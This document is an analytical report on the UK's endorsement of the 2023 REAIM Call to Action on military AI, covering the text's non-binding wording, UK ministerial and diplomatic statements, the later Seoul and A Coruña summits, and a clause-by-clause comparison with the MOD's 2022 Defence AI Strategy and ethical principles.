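# The UK's endorsement of the 2023 REAIM Call to Action on military AI

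## What did the UK endorse in The Hague?

The REAIM Call to Action is a non-binding statement on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). A group of governments, including the United Kingdom, agreed it in The Hague on 16 February 2023, at the close of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The text has 25 numbered paragraphs on four pages and covers military AI in general, from analysing intelligence data to planning operations.

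### The summit

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the two-day meeting, with South Korea as co-host. In a letter to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), the two Dutch ministers traced the summit to a parliamentary motion of April 2019 and put attendance at around 2,000 people from more than 100 countries, including 80 government delegations. Companies, universities and campaign groups took part in the open sessions. Government representatives, many of them ministers, also met behind closed doors on the second day, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine did not attend, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

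Governments were already discussing autonomous weapon systems, one part of military AI, at the UN. These are broadly weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. A group of governmental experts had met regularly on the subject since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. It produced 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019 and then made little progress towards a ban.

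But armed forces use AI for much besides weapons. The Dutch ministers mentioned data analysis, decision support, intelligence and surveillance. The UN group's mandate covered these uses only where they bore on autonomous weapons, whereas REAIM was to cover military AI as a whole. The ministers also made clear that REAIM was not an alternative platform for formal negotiation or decisions on autonomous weapons, which probably explains why the word "weapon" does not occur in the Call to Action.

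### What the verbs commit a government to

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) contains the full wording. It has a preamble, followed by 16 paragraphs of shared views and nine more under the heading "Our call to action". The verb in each paragraph matters a good deal because the text has so little else to hold a government to.

Most of the first 16 paragraphs open with a verb of opinion ("acknowledge", "recognise", "note", "stress" or "see a need"). Endorsers recognise, for instance, that AI could reduce harm to civilians (paragraph 2) and that they cannot fully anticipate what its introduction will bring (paragraph 3). It is hard to see how a government could breach such a statement without publicly denying it. On international law, too, endorsers "stress the paramount importance" of using military AI in full accordance with their legal obligations (preamble).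 Reuters reported this as a commitment, which is stronger than "stress", but the difference matters little because international law binds states anyway.

The last nine paragraphs are mostly requests. Endorsers invite states to build up knowledge through research and training (paragraph 18) and universities and think tanks to propose practical solutions (paragraph 22). They also call on companies to share good practice, subject to national security and commercial secrecy (paragraph 23). Endorsing states are among the states invited, so they are expected to act on some of these requests themselves.

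The endorsers speak firmly about their own future conduct only twice. In paragraph 6 they declare that "we will work to ensure" that people stay responsible and accountable for the decisions they take with military AI. "Work to ensure" is a promise of effort, not of a result. "Will" is also typical of non-binding texts. *‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions* (Hill, 2024) explains that treaties use "shall", while non-binding instruments use "will" and express intentions instead of obligations. Jeremy Hill is a treaty lawyer who advises the UK's foreign ministry, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), so his account is a fair guide to how British officials would read the phrase.

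Paragraph 6 is also about responsibility rather than control. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after a few seconds' thought is still accountable for the decision, and so is a commander who authorised the system hours earlier and had no part in the particular strike. A state could keep its promise under paragraph 6 in both cases. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase that does not appear in the Call to Action.

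The other commitment is in paragraph 17, where endorsers "are committed to continuing the global dialogue" on responsible military AI and to including companies, academics and civil society in it. A government can meet this commitment by attending talks such as the later REAIM summits in Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026). Paragraph 11 contains a weaker version, in which endorsers "strive to continue to engage" with the many parties involved in developing and using military AI.

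### The paragraphs that outsiders can check

Six paragraphs have enough content for an outsider to compare them with what a state does, even where the verb is weak.

Paragraph 19 is the simplest to check. In it, endorsers invite states to develop "national frameworks, strategies and principles" on responsible military AI. The paragraph sets no standard for their content, and the UK had already published a defence AI strategy and five ethical principles in June 2022, so it could meet the invitation without publishing anything new.

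Under paragraph 14, endorsers promote the exchange of good practices and lessons learnt among states so that governments better understand one another's national policies. They also affirm the importance of sharing by the private sector. Evidence of sharing by a state would include published guidance, joint workshops and briefings to other governments. Allies may well exchange lessons in private, so a thin public record would not prove that a state had not shared its own.

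Paragraph 8 covers the timing of AI adoption. Failure to adopt AI in good time "may result in a military disadvantage", while adoption "without sufficient research, testing and assurance may result in inadvertent harm". (Assurance means gathering evidence that a system is safe and does what its users need.) Endorsers also see a need to exchange more lessons about reducing risk. A state that put AI systems into service before testing them properly would be acting against the paragraph's plain meaning. But nobody has said how much testing is sufficient, and a defence ministry that wants to move quickly can cite the warning about military disadvantage as easily as a critic can cite the one about harm.

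Under paragraph 13, which covers training, military personnel who use AI "should sufficiently understand" the characteristics of the systems, the possible consequences of using them, and limitations such as bias in the data. Endorsers conclude that this requires research, education and training, including on how far users should rely on a system's output. The worry behind the last point is that an operator who trusts a machine too much will stop noticing its errors. Course syllabuses, training requirements and audits would all count as evidence of whether an endorser has acted on this.

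Paragraph 10, on data, is the most detailed of the six. Endorsers affirm that states should collect, use, share, archive and delete data for AI systems in ways consistent with international law and with the relevant national and regional rules. They add that "adequate" mechanisms for data protection and data quality should be in place from the early design phase, and that these should extend to training data, the material an AI system learns from. An auditor can therefore check whether the controls existed when design work began or were added later. The evidence will usually be in internal project files, so outsiders can check whether a rule exists more easily than whether anyone follows it.

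Paragraph 12 is the hardest to apply. Endorsers reiterate the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" when armed forces use AI, while keeping in view "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The final clause could mean that states must design oversight a real person can exercise, since people tire and cannot review hundreds of recommendations an hour. It could also mean that less oversight is acceptable when events move too fast for people. Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* read the clause the second way, as a caveat, and set it beside a retired German general's remark at the summit that a human always has to make the decision, though "there are exceptions". Because the wording supports both readings, a state's own policy on human control is a better guide to its position than its support for paragraph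 12.

The Call to Action does not define "AI", "responsible", "human oversight" or "military domain". It includes no deadlines or requests for progress reports, and it creates no body to review what states do or respond when a state falls short. The Dutch government announced a Global Commission on military AI at the same summit, but its role was to give strategic advice, not to supervise anyone.

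### What it means to endorse

Endorsement is a political act in which a government agrees to be listed as a supporter. The Call to Action has no signature block and no provision on entry into force. It also lacks the express disclaimer of legal effect that often appears in non-binding texts (Hill gives several examples), so its status follows from its form and vocabulary.

Under UK government guidance, the intention to create legal obligations distinguishes a treaty from a memorandum of understanding, and "there is no hybrid". A peer read out this guidance in a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate* (2022). UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* explains that the government must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days, during which either House can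 object. Ministers have no duty even to notify Parliament of non-binding instruments, and MPs have no established route to debate them.

In May 2022, nine months before the Hague summit, the Foreign Office minister Amanda Milling told a Lords committee that the government did not accept that any convention had ever required it routinely to publish non-binding arrangements or submit them for scrutiny, in a letter quoted in the same debate on Parallel Parliament. Peers were still complaining in March 2026 that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026). The UK could therefore endorse the Call to Action without a vote, a debate or a statement to either House, and the lack of a parliamentary record would be normal for a text of this kind.

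A non-binding text can still have some indirect legal relevance. In May 2026 the drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, provisionally defined non-binding agreements as written agreements that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. Fife (2026), the committee's chair, explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* that the words "as such" are there because some members had pointed out that a non-binding agreement may, for example, count as later practice that helps lawyers interpret an existing treaty. The Call to Action fits this definition awkwardly, because the definition covers only agreements among states and international organisations, whereas the Call also invites support from companies and research institutes. It is also so general that a court would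 find little in it to use. Its weight is political. Other governments, MPs and campaigners can quote it back to a state that endorsed it.

### Who endorsed it

The proof that the UK endorsed the Call to Action is a single entry in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), which lists "UK" between Turkey and the US. The entry includes no minister's name, explanatory statement or reservation. According to the page, the listed countries underline the need to put responsible AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help. This description is weaker than paragraph 6 of the text they endorsed.

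The published list has 57 names: 56 UN member states and Palestine. Dutch foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra gave the total as "more than 60 countries" in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023), and Reuters gave the same figure. Courthouse News counted 60, plus 20 that attended but had not signed. The ministers' June letter in the Tweede Kamer papers gave "more than 50", with a footnote to the online list. None of these sources explains the discrepancy. Hoekstra may have rounded up or counted delegations that did not confirm, but that is a guess. The published list is the best evidence, and Just Security also counted 57.

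China, France, the UK and the US, four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, are on the Dutch list of endorsers. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse, and Austria, a leading supporter of a ban on autonomous weapons, is not on the list either. Some later reporting has confused China's position. In February 2026 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn described the 2023 and 2024 summits together and wrote that around 60 nations, "excluding China", had endorsed a "blueprint for action", which is true only of the 2024 Seoul text. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* distinguished the two summits and, like the Dutch list, counted China among the 2023 endorsers.

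### Too modest, or as much as China and the US would accept?

Critics responded within days. In *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called both the Call and a separate US-led declaration launched at the same summit "vague and incoherent" and accused them of resisting the momentum towards binding rules. The Australian group Safe Ground pointed out, in Gizmodo's *Australian rights group calls the summit a ‘missed opportunity’*, that the Call did not mention autonomous weapons. Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that it lacked any enforcement mechanism and added language that obscured the way to a binding instrument. The preamble names "unintended escalation" as a concern but no later paragraph takes it up, so experts cited by Reuters slightly overstated the problem when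 they said that the statement failed to address the risk of AI escalating a conflict.

Other critics accepted a voluntary text but thought this one was poorly designed. In *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, Teeratanabodee (2023) objected that it treats logistics software and "killer robots" alike, and that companies and civil society did not help draft it. The Dutch ministers wrote that the text reflected their conversations with those groups, so the dispute seems to be about whether the groups should have helped write the text rather than only been consulted. Teeratanabodee also proposed that each endorser draw up a national roadmap and report on it at the next summit. This would have taken little effort and made it much easier to check whether endorsers were following the text.

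Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* argues that the term "responsible AI" is loose enough for each state to define as it likes, and that governments can use voluntary declarations to look active while they avoid legal rules. That risk is real, but the Call did not close off a treaty on autonomous weapons, since the UN talks went on and the Dutch government still supported a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law.

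The organisers replied by pointing to the summit's breadth. In their letter, the Dutch ministers called the US and China the two most important players in the field and said that, with both involved, the summit had achieved its aim of starting a broad global dialogue. An internal Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs memo of April 2023, *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans*, said more bluntly that binding agreements on military AI make sense only if enough countries support them. Hoekstra also argued that AI called for risk management more than for traditional arms control.

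Later events support the organisers on one point, since a stronger text in 2023 might well have lost China, the US or both. China did not endorse the more detailed Seoul text. The US did, but the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the UK as an endorser and not the US or China. Yet the organisers had presented the Call as a first step towards international agreements, and on that the critics have been right so far, because both of the powers whose presence justified the modest wording had dropped out by the third summit.

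## What have the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence said and done about it?

British ministers and officials have said a fair amount about the REAIM summits but almost nothing about the Call to Action itself. The UK also co-hosted the second summit, paid for expert papers on military AI, co-sponsored a UN resolution and endorsed the texts from the 2024 and 2026 summits.

### The first months

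When governments agreed the Call, the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published an announcement with the text and country list attached. Four web searches found no British equivalent from February or March 2023. They covered Foreign Office and Ministry of Defence announcements, ministerial speeches, written answers to parliamentary questions, and Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The searches were not exhaustive, so one may exist.

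The earliest British account found is a set of minutes from the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel. The ministry set up the panel in 2021 to get advice and challenge from academics, industry and civil society, according to *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*. The panel cannot make decisions.

On 19 April 2023, two months after the summit, Air Vice-Marshal David Arthurton, the MOD's director of strategy and military digitisation, reported back to the ministry's AI ethics panel. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Readout and Actions* (2023), the British delegation included Stephen Lillie of the FCDO and aimed to position the UK as a "thoughtful, leading voice". The minutes do not mention any minister attending.

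The delegation ran a workshop on the UK's approach to AI in defence, based on the five ethical principles the MOD published in 2022. Sixty people filled the room, and Arthurton reported an "engaged debate". Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute, a panel member, added that Spanish and Italian articles had covered the British approach. So there was some interest abroad, but the MOD was assessing its own event, and sixty people is a small share of the summit's roughly 2,000 participants.

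Arthurton then turned to the two texts launched in The Hague. The minutes describe an American text on AI "rules of the road" and a Dutch "REAIM Summit Declaration", which must be the Call to Action, though that title does not appear. The MOD redacted the rest of that paragraph, all of the next, the start of the one after and several points from the discussion that followed. The readable parts contain no opinion of either text and no reason for endorsing the Dutch one, and they do not mention that the UK had endorsed it.

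After a redaction, the text shows officials thinking about publicising their "one year on" progress to "further showcase UK thought leadership". "One year on" probably refers to the Defence AI Strategy, which was two months short of its first anniversary. The panel's chair, Damian Parmenter, also wanted "substantive language" in the defence strategy because the UK hoped to be a thought leader. In the unredacted text, officials treated the summit mainly as a place to show British policy to other countries, not as a source of new work for the MOD, though the redacted passages could show otherwise.

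The public could not read any of this at the time. After a House of Lords committee pressed for more openness, the government promised in February 2024 to publish the minutes of the panel's first six meetings. On 19 April 2024, more than a year after the summit, a minister told the Lords that the MOD had just published them.

### What ministers and diplomats have said since

The first of these public statements came in February 2024, in the government's reply to the same Lords committee, which had been studying AI in weapon systems. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), ministers gave REAIM as their first example of British work on international standards and wrote that the UK had "played a prominent role" in the Hague summit, which had featured "high-level representation from 100 countries". That figure looks too high, since both Arthurton and the Dutch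 ministers put the number of governments represented at about 80. Ministers did not explain what the UK's role was, and the workshop and the delegation are the only documented candidates.

The reply mentions REAIM once more. The committee had asked the government to apply the Bletchley Declaration, the AI safety statement from a summit the UK hosted in November 2023, to defence. Ministers answered that the MOD was already working through forums such as REAIM and the UN expert group on autonomous weapons "to shape global AI developments". Neither passage mentions the Call to Action. Ministers described the UN group as the most appropriate forum for negotiations on autonomous weapons, so they seem to have seen REAIM as a supplement to it.

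Two months later Minto (2024), a defence minister, told the Lords in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* that the UK was working with allies to "develop and champion a set of norms and standards for responsible military AI". He named neither REAIM nor the Call. He also said that the key safeguard "is not a definition or document" but human involvement throughout a system's life. He was answering peers who wanted a definition of autonomous weapons and a treaty on them, not discussing the Call, but this view may explain why he didn't mention a four-page voluntary text.

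The way officials talked about REAIM changed little after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. On 19 December 2024, James Kariuki, the UK's deputy permanent representative to the UN, delivered the statement *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* at a Security Council meeting on AI. He welcomed "progress to increase international understanding in a military context" through the REAIM summit and the US-led Political Declaration, but did not mention the Call to Action.

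The fullest British statement on military AI in this period is the UK Government's *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges*, a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting governments' views for a report. It uses similar wording to welcome progress through "initiatives like the REAIM Summits, which the UK co-hosted in 2024", and through the Political Declaration. It also mentions British support for the Global Commission on military AI that the Dutch had launched in The Hague, but again does not mention the Call.

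The submission is much more specific than the Call to Action about what states could do next. British officials suggested that future talks should concentrate on "tangible, effective and appropriate measures", such as new communication channels between states, confidence-building measures and arms control agreements that take account of military AI. They gave these as examples of what could help and did not propose a treaty. The officials also asked for "universally agreed terminology", which seems slightly inconsistent with the government's refusal in February 2024 to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. They might reply that the submission dealt with military AI beyond such weapons.

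In October 2025 British diplomats spoke in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Their statement, the UK Government's *Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures* (2025), is mostly about cyber security. On military AI, the diplomats said that the Defence AI Strategy and the ethical principles set out the UK's commitment, and that the UK was "pleased to co-sponsor" a resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea. They praised the two countries' "continued leadership in this area" but did not name REAIM, their best-known project in this field.

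None of these statements, from February 2024 to October 2025, contains the words "Call to Action". Brevity may explain this, since a diplomat with a few minutes to speak will name a summit and not its documents. But Kariuki and the 2025 submission both mentioned the Political Declaration, another non-binding text from February 2023. The Declaration, however, has no summit series of its own and can only be mentioned by title, whereas "REAIM" may have been shorthand for the summits and their texts together. The safest reading is that British officials valued the REAIM meetings enough to mention them repeatedly and did not think they had to report on the Call.

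Of seven sets of minutes from the Ministry of Defence's (MOD) AI Ethics Advisory Panel, dated April 2023 to December 2025, only two contain any discussion of REAIM, and each followed a summit. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) records a meeting on 3 December 2025, two months before the third summit, to discuss an update of the MOD's policy on responsible AI, but does not mention the summit. Members complained that the government's Strategic Defence Review had said too little about the MOD's responsibility for shaping the norms and law on military AI. They called this "a missed opportunity" and thought the ministry could be more ambitious.

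### The US-led Political Declaration

Stop Killer Robots' *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) recalled that the US launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy alongside the Call to Action in The Hague. The Dutch government led on the Call, which came out of the summit's discussions, while the Declaration was a separate American initiative.

Searches found no page giving the date the UK joined the Declaration. British support was public by 19 December 2024, when Kariuki welcomed the text in the Security Council, but the UK may well have joined much earlier. The MOD's account from April 2023 does not establish the date, because the redactions begin straight after the sentence that mentions the launch.

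### Co-hosting the Seoul summit

The UK's best-documented contribution to REAIM is co-hosting the second summit, which South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Singapore's defence minister listed the co-hosts as Singapore, the Netherlands, Kenya and the United Kingdom in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2024). More than 90 states sent representatives to the ministerial roundtable, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

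This time the UK sent a minister, Lord Coaker, the defence minister in the House of Lords, along with the MOD's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), officials told the panel later that month that this "demonstrated our strong commitment to the REAIM process". Asian Lite's *Boost for Indo-Pacific security cooperation as Coaker visits region* (2024) describes the summit as one stop on a tour of South Korea and Vietnam to strengthen British relationships in the region.

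In Seoul, UK officials also had their own aim of getting governments to pay more attention to strategic stability and escalation, meaning the danger that military AI could make a crisis between armed powers harder to control. They hosted a breakout session on how to do so. Just Security's *Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI* reports that Brianna Rosen spoke at a British government panel on strategic security risks, which was probably this session. The Call to Action mentions unintended escalation only in its preamble, so the UK was trying to fill a gap in the 2023 text.

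At the summit, British officials saw "a lot more focus" on applying principles and standards at the tactical level. This partly answers Stop Killer Robots, which had said the summit was unlikely to deliver practical commitments. The officials also found that the broad attendance helped to win political support but made it difficult to balance high-level and technical discussion.

The summit produced a second non-binding text, the Blueprint for Action. It covered the technical, ethical and operational sides of military AI and emphasised compliance with international law, human oversight and risk assessment, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). India and Israel attended the summit but, like China, did not endorse the text.

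As in 2023, the evidence that the UK endorsed the Blueprint comes from the host. The Readable's *Full statement* (2024) reproduced the text South Korea released and reported 61 supporting countries, including the UK and the US. The panel minutes, written about two weeks after the summit, cover the UK's hosting, attendance and aims but do not mention the Blueprint.

### Paying for expert advice

The Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) has its secretariat at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank. The commission's main report (GC REAIM, 2025) lists the FCDO among the organisations that took part in or supported its meetings and other activities in 2024 and 2025. The list also includes the Brookings Institution and the University of Edinburgh Law School, and does not distinguish organisations that paid from those that attended.

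The FCDO funded GC REAIM's series of expert policy notes, but the experts "maintained full discretion" over their topics, according to the commission's publications page. The nine notes listed there include Vincent Boulanin's on the risks of building generative AI into weapon systems and Ingvild Bode's on emerging norms on human control. Others cover the assessment of autonomous weapons and the use of systems engineering to make military AI more responsible.

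Funding the notes is a more concrete act than any of the statements above, though the notes do not represent the views of the commission as a whole, let alone those of the British government. The funding also fits the Call to Action, in which endorsers invite universities and think tanks to propose practical solutions, but nothing shows that the FCDO had that invitation in mind when it paid for the series.

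### The UN resolutions

The Dutch and South Koreans also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain, on 24 December 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life, encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks, and asked for the Secretary-General's report. Five days before the adoption, Kariuki had told the Security Council that the resolution was "an important opportunity" to advance safe and responsible development.

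In October 2025 the UK co-sponsored the follow-up resolution, which the General Assembly adopted as resolution 80/58. Co-sponsoring is a stronger sign of support than voting in favour, because co-sponsors put their names to a draft before the vote. The resolution creates no legal duties for the UK, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

UN talks also include every member state, among them Russia, which the REAIM organisers excluded. GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) describes the UN process as more formal and inclusive than REAIM, with a first informal meeting due in Geneva in June 2026. The UK has supported both processes, although a government that wanted to keep only one would have a case for choosing the UN on these grounds.

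### Endorsing the A Coruña text

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a postponement noted in the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The UK was less prominent in the preparations than it had been in 2024. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations before the summit, in partnership with France, Kenya and Pakistan, according to *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), a report by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The UK was not one of those six countries, though British officials may have taken part as guests.

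The UK did endorse the result, the Pathways to Action. Press reports that day put the number of endorsing countries at 35. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs kept its list open, and by July 2026 it had 45 names, including Austria, which had stayed off the 2023 list. That is still fewer than the 57 names in 2023 and the 61 countries in 2024. The UK is on the lists for all three texts, unlike the US and China, so its support for REAIM has so far outlasted that of the US, its closest ally.

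The Pathways text, published by REAIM, has 28 paragraphs and is more practical than the Call to Action. Endorsers still only "invite" states, companies and others to act, but the invitations now include risk assessments before deployment, legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, audit trails, incident reporting, and training before personnel use a system in operations. Under the text, states should also consider crisis-communication arrangements to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. That was the UK's theme in Seoul, although British officials said at the time that other governments shared it.

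Much of the text was probably easy for the MOD to endorse. It lets the "nature and degree of human involvement" depend on the operational context, the function and the system's technical characteristics. British officials had described their own standard of context-appropriate human involvement to the UN in very similar terms the year before. Endorsers also encourage each country to designate a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. By September 2024 the MOD had appointed 18 Responsible AI Senior Officers, one for each defence organisation, which is not quite the same as designating a single national contact.

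The Pathways text also names the Call to Action twice, while the British statements never name it. In paragraph 7, endorsers build on the Call and the Blueprint and declare that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of their principles. In paragraph 26, they invite states to engage with their national industries and raise awareness of all three REAIM texts. The UK endorsed that paragraph, so it now has a specific reason to tell British defence companies about the Call to Action.

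## How does the Call to Action relate to the 2022 Defence AI Strategy?

British officials never mentioned the Call to Action by name, probably in part because the MOD already had its own longer and mostly firmer policy. In June 2022, eight months before the Hague summit, the ministry published the Defence AI Strategy, a plan for adopting AI across the armed forces and influencing its use abroad. The ministry also published an accompanying policy statement, Ambitious, Safe, Responsible, which contains five ethical principles.

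### What the strategy set out to do

The government announced the strategy to Parliament on 15 June 2022 in a written statement, *Defence AI Strategy Launch* (Hansard, 2022). It promised to use AI "responsibly", but the statement was mainly about modernising the armed forces to "secure our military edge".

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) had four objectives. The MOD wanted to become "AI ready", with skilled staff, usable data and enough computing power. It wanted to adopt AI "at pace and scale", and to strengthen the British companies and universities that develop the technology. The fourth objective was to "shape global AI developments to promote security, stability and democratic values".

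Most of the document is about the first three objectives. The MOD already had more than 200 AI research and development programmes, and in 2021 British soldiers on an exercise tried a machine-learning system that analysed terrain and cut planning time. But of the strategy's aims, the fourth best explains why the UK would attend a summit like REAIM. Ministers wrote that there must be no "race to the bottom" in military AI. They planned to build coalitions with like-minded countries and also to work with those "traditionally less aligned with the UK", including potential adversaries, to reduce the risk of accidents and miscalculation. REAIM suited this purpose because China attended.

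The connection between the Call to Action and the Defence AI Strategy is an inference, since the strategy does not name the Dutch summit. The strategy describes the UN talks on autonomous weapons as central to British efforts on international norms.

The UK also had a more practical motive for endorsing the Call to Action. The 2022 Defence AI Strategy describes the MOD's "immediate challenge" as stopping ethical questions, and the policies built around them, from impeding its own "legitimate, responsible and ethical development of AI". That concern would give the MOD reason to prefer norms that left it room to build AI-enabled weapons, as the Call to Action does.

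### The five principles

The MOD and the government's data ethics centre developed the principles together, consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes this work. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the principles apply to every use of AI in defence, from office software to weapons, throughout a system's life.

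Human-centricity requires the MOD to assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including MOD staff, civilians and the targets of military action. Using a system may be unethical if the harm outweighs the benefit, but the MOD also thinks it may sometimes be unethical not to use AI.

The principle of responsibility is stricter. Someone must be answerable for each part of a system from development to decommissioning, and the MOD must specify how humans exercise control over the system. There must be "no deployment or use without clear lines of responsibility and accountability".

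The principle of understanding requires people who work with an AI system to know enough about it for their role, which may include where not to use it and how it could fail. Designers must build in ways to interpret the system. If its workings remain unclear, the MOD must still be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable for it.

Bias and harm mitigation requires those in charge to look for and reduce unexpected biases and harms, such as those that arise when training data are skewed or a unit moves a system to a new setting. Reliability requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The MOD must keep testing them, especially if they continue to learn after they enter service.

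The word "must" occurs throughout, but these are ministry policies, not laws, and the MOD can change them. Several also contain qualifiers such as "appropriately", "suitably" and "wherever possible", which leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them.

### Context-appropriate human involvement

The MOD has a separate standard for human control of weapons. Ambitious, Safe, Responsible requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time or control it beforehand by setting the limits within which it operates. In the MOD's example, a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons may need defences that open fire faster than a human could react. If a person had to supervise those defences in real time, the ship could be lost.

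The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, which answered a UN resolution of December 2023, gave a fuller definition of human involvement. Its type and timing depend on factors such as the weapon's purpose, the surroundings, the threat, the time available and the risk of the system behaving in unintended ways. Qualified people must be able to "influence, direct or limit" what the system does. Their involvement must amount to "meaningful human control", sufficient to satisfy British policy, the ethical principles and international humanitarian law. Many of the campaigners who use the same phrase want it written into a new treaty, but British officials saw no gap in existing law.

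British officials also state that the UK has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop them. The submission defines these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. Because the MOD itself judges what involvement each context requires, the statement rules out only weapons that fail the MOD's own standard, and a critic could fairly call this circular. The MOD replies that the possible uses vary too much for a single rule, and that limits set early in a system's design would be arbitrary and soon out of date. This is a reasonable argument against one rule for every weapon, but not against requiring a minimum level of human involvement for the most dangerous ones.

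### The two texts clause by clause

The table compares six paragraphs of the Call to Action with the two British documents of June 2022.

| Paragraph of the Call | What endorsers agreed | British policy in June 2022 | British text compared with the Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | They "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions | Responsibility: no deployment or use without clear lines of accountability | Stronger |
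| 8 | Slow adoption may bring military disadvantage; premature adoption may cause harm | Reliability: systems must be demonstrably reliable. Strategy: adopt AI "at pace and scale" | Stronger on testing, with more pressure for speed |
| 10 | Lawful handling of data from collection to deletion, with controls from the early design phase | Strategy: protocols for accurate data and against bias. Reliability: data protection and privacy | Slightly weaker |
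| 12 | "Appropriate safeguards and human oversight", bearing in mind human limitations | Context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | Stronger on weapons, about equal on other uses |
| 13 | Users "should sufficiently understand" AI systems and limitations such as bias, with training on reliance | Understanding: staff must have suitable knowledge and training. Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must reduce bias | Stronger, except on over-reliance |
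| 19 | They invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles | The UK had published a strategy and principles and encouraged others to do likewise | About equal, and already met |

The British texts are usually stronger because the MOD was instructing its own staff, while the Dutch needed wording that dozens of governments could accept.

The strategy contains the same tension between speed and testing as paragraph 8 of the Call. The MOD promised a comprehensive framework for testing and assurance, with risks reduced as far as reasonably practical. But it also wanted to build a culture "prepared to tolerate increased risk", give users basic versions of products early, and have some new algorithms ready within hours. Ministers argued that safety does not impede innovation. That may be true when a project has months for testing, but it is harder to believe when an algorithm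 is needed within hours.

The Call goes further than the strategy only on data. The strategy's stated priority is "that data is exploited", and the MOD complained that it too often undervalued or even discarded its data. The strategy covers privacy and the accuracy of data sets, but it does not cover deletion or require controls from the early design phase. The gap may be smaller in practice, because data protection law still applies and the MOD has a separate data strategy from 2021.

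On paragraph 13, the British documents require training but do not single out over-reliance. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, members of its AI ethics panel raised automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, when they discussed an update of the policy in December 2025. They also wanted ways for people to disagree with the machine's output.

British policy also helps interpret the ambiguous last clause of paragraph 12, on human limitations. The hypersonic example puts the UK close to the view that less real-time supervision is acceptable when events move too fast for humans, although the MOD would say that this moves human control to an earlier stage rather than reducing it.

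### Paragraph 19 as an example

In paragraph 19, endorsers invite states to develop "national frameworks, strategies and principles" on responsible military AI. By June 2022 the UK had a strategy and five principles, which the MOD described as an "ethical framework". The UK therefore had nothing left to do under this paragraph in February 2023, because it already had all three and the invitation does not extend to updating older documents.

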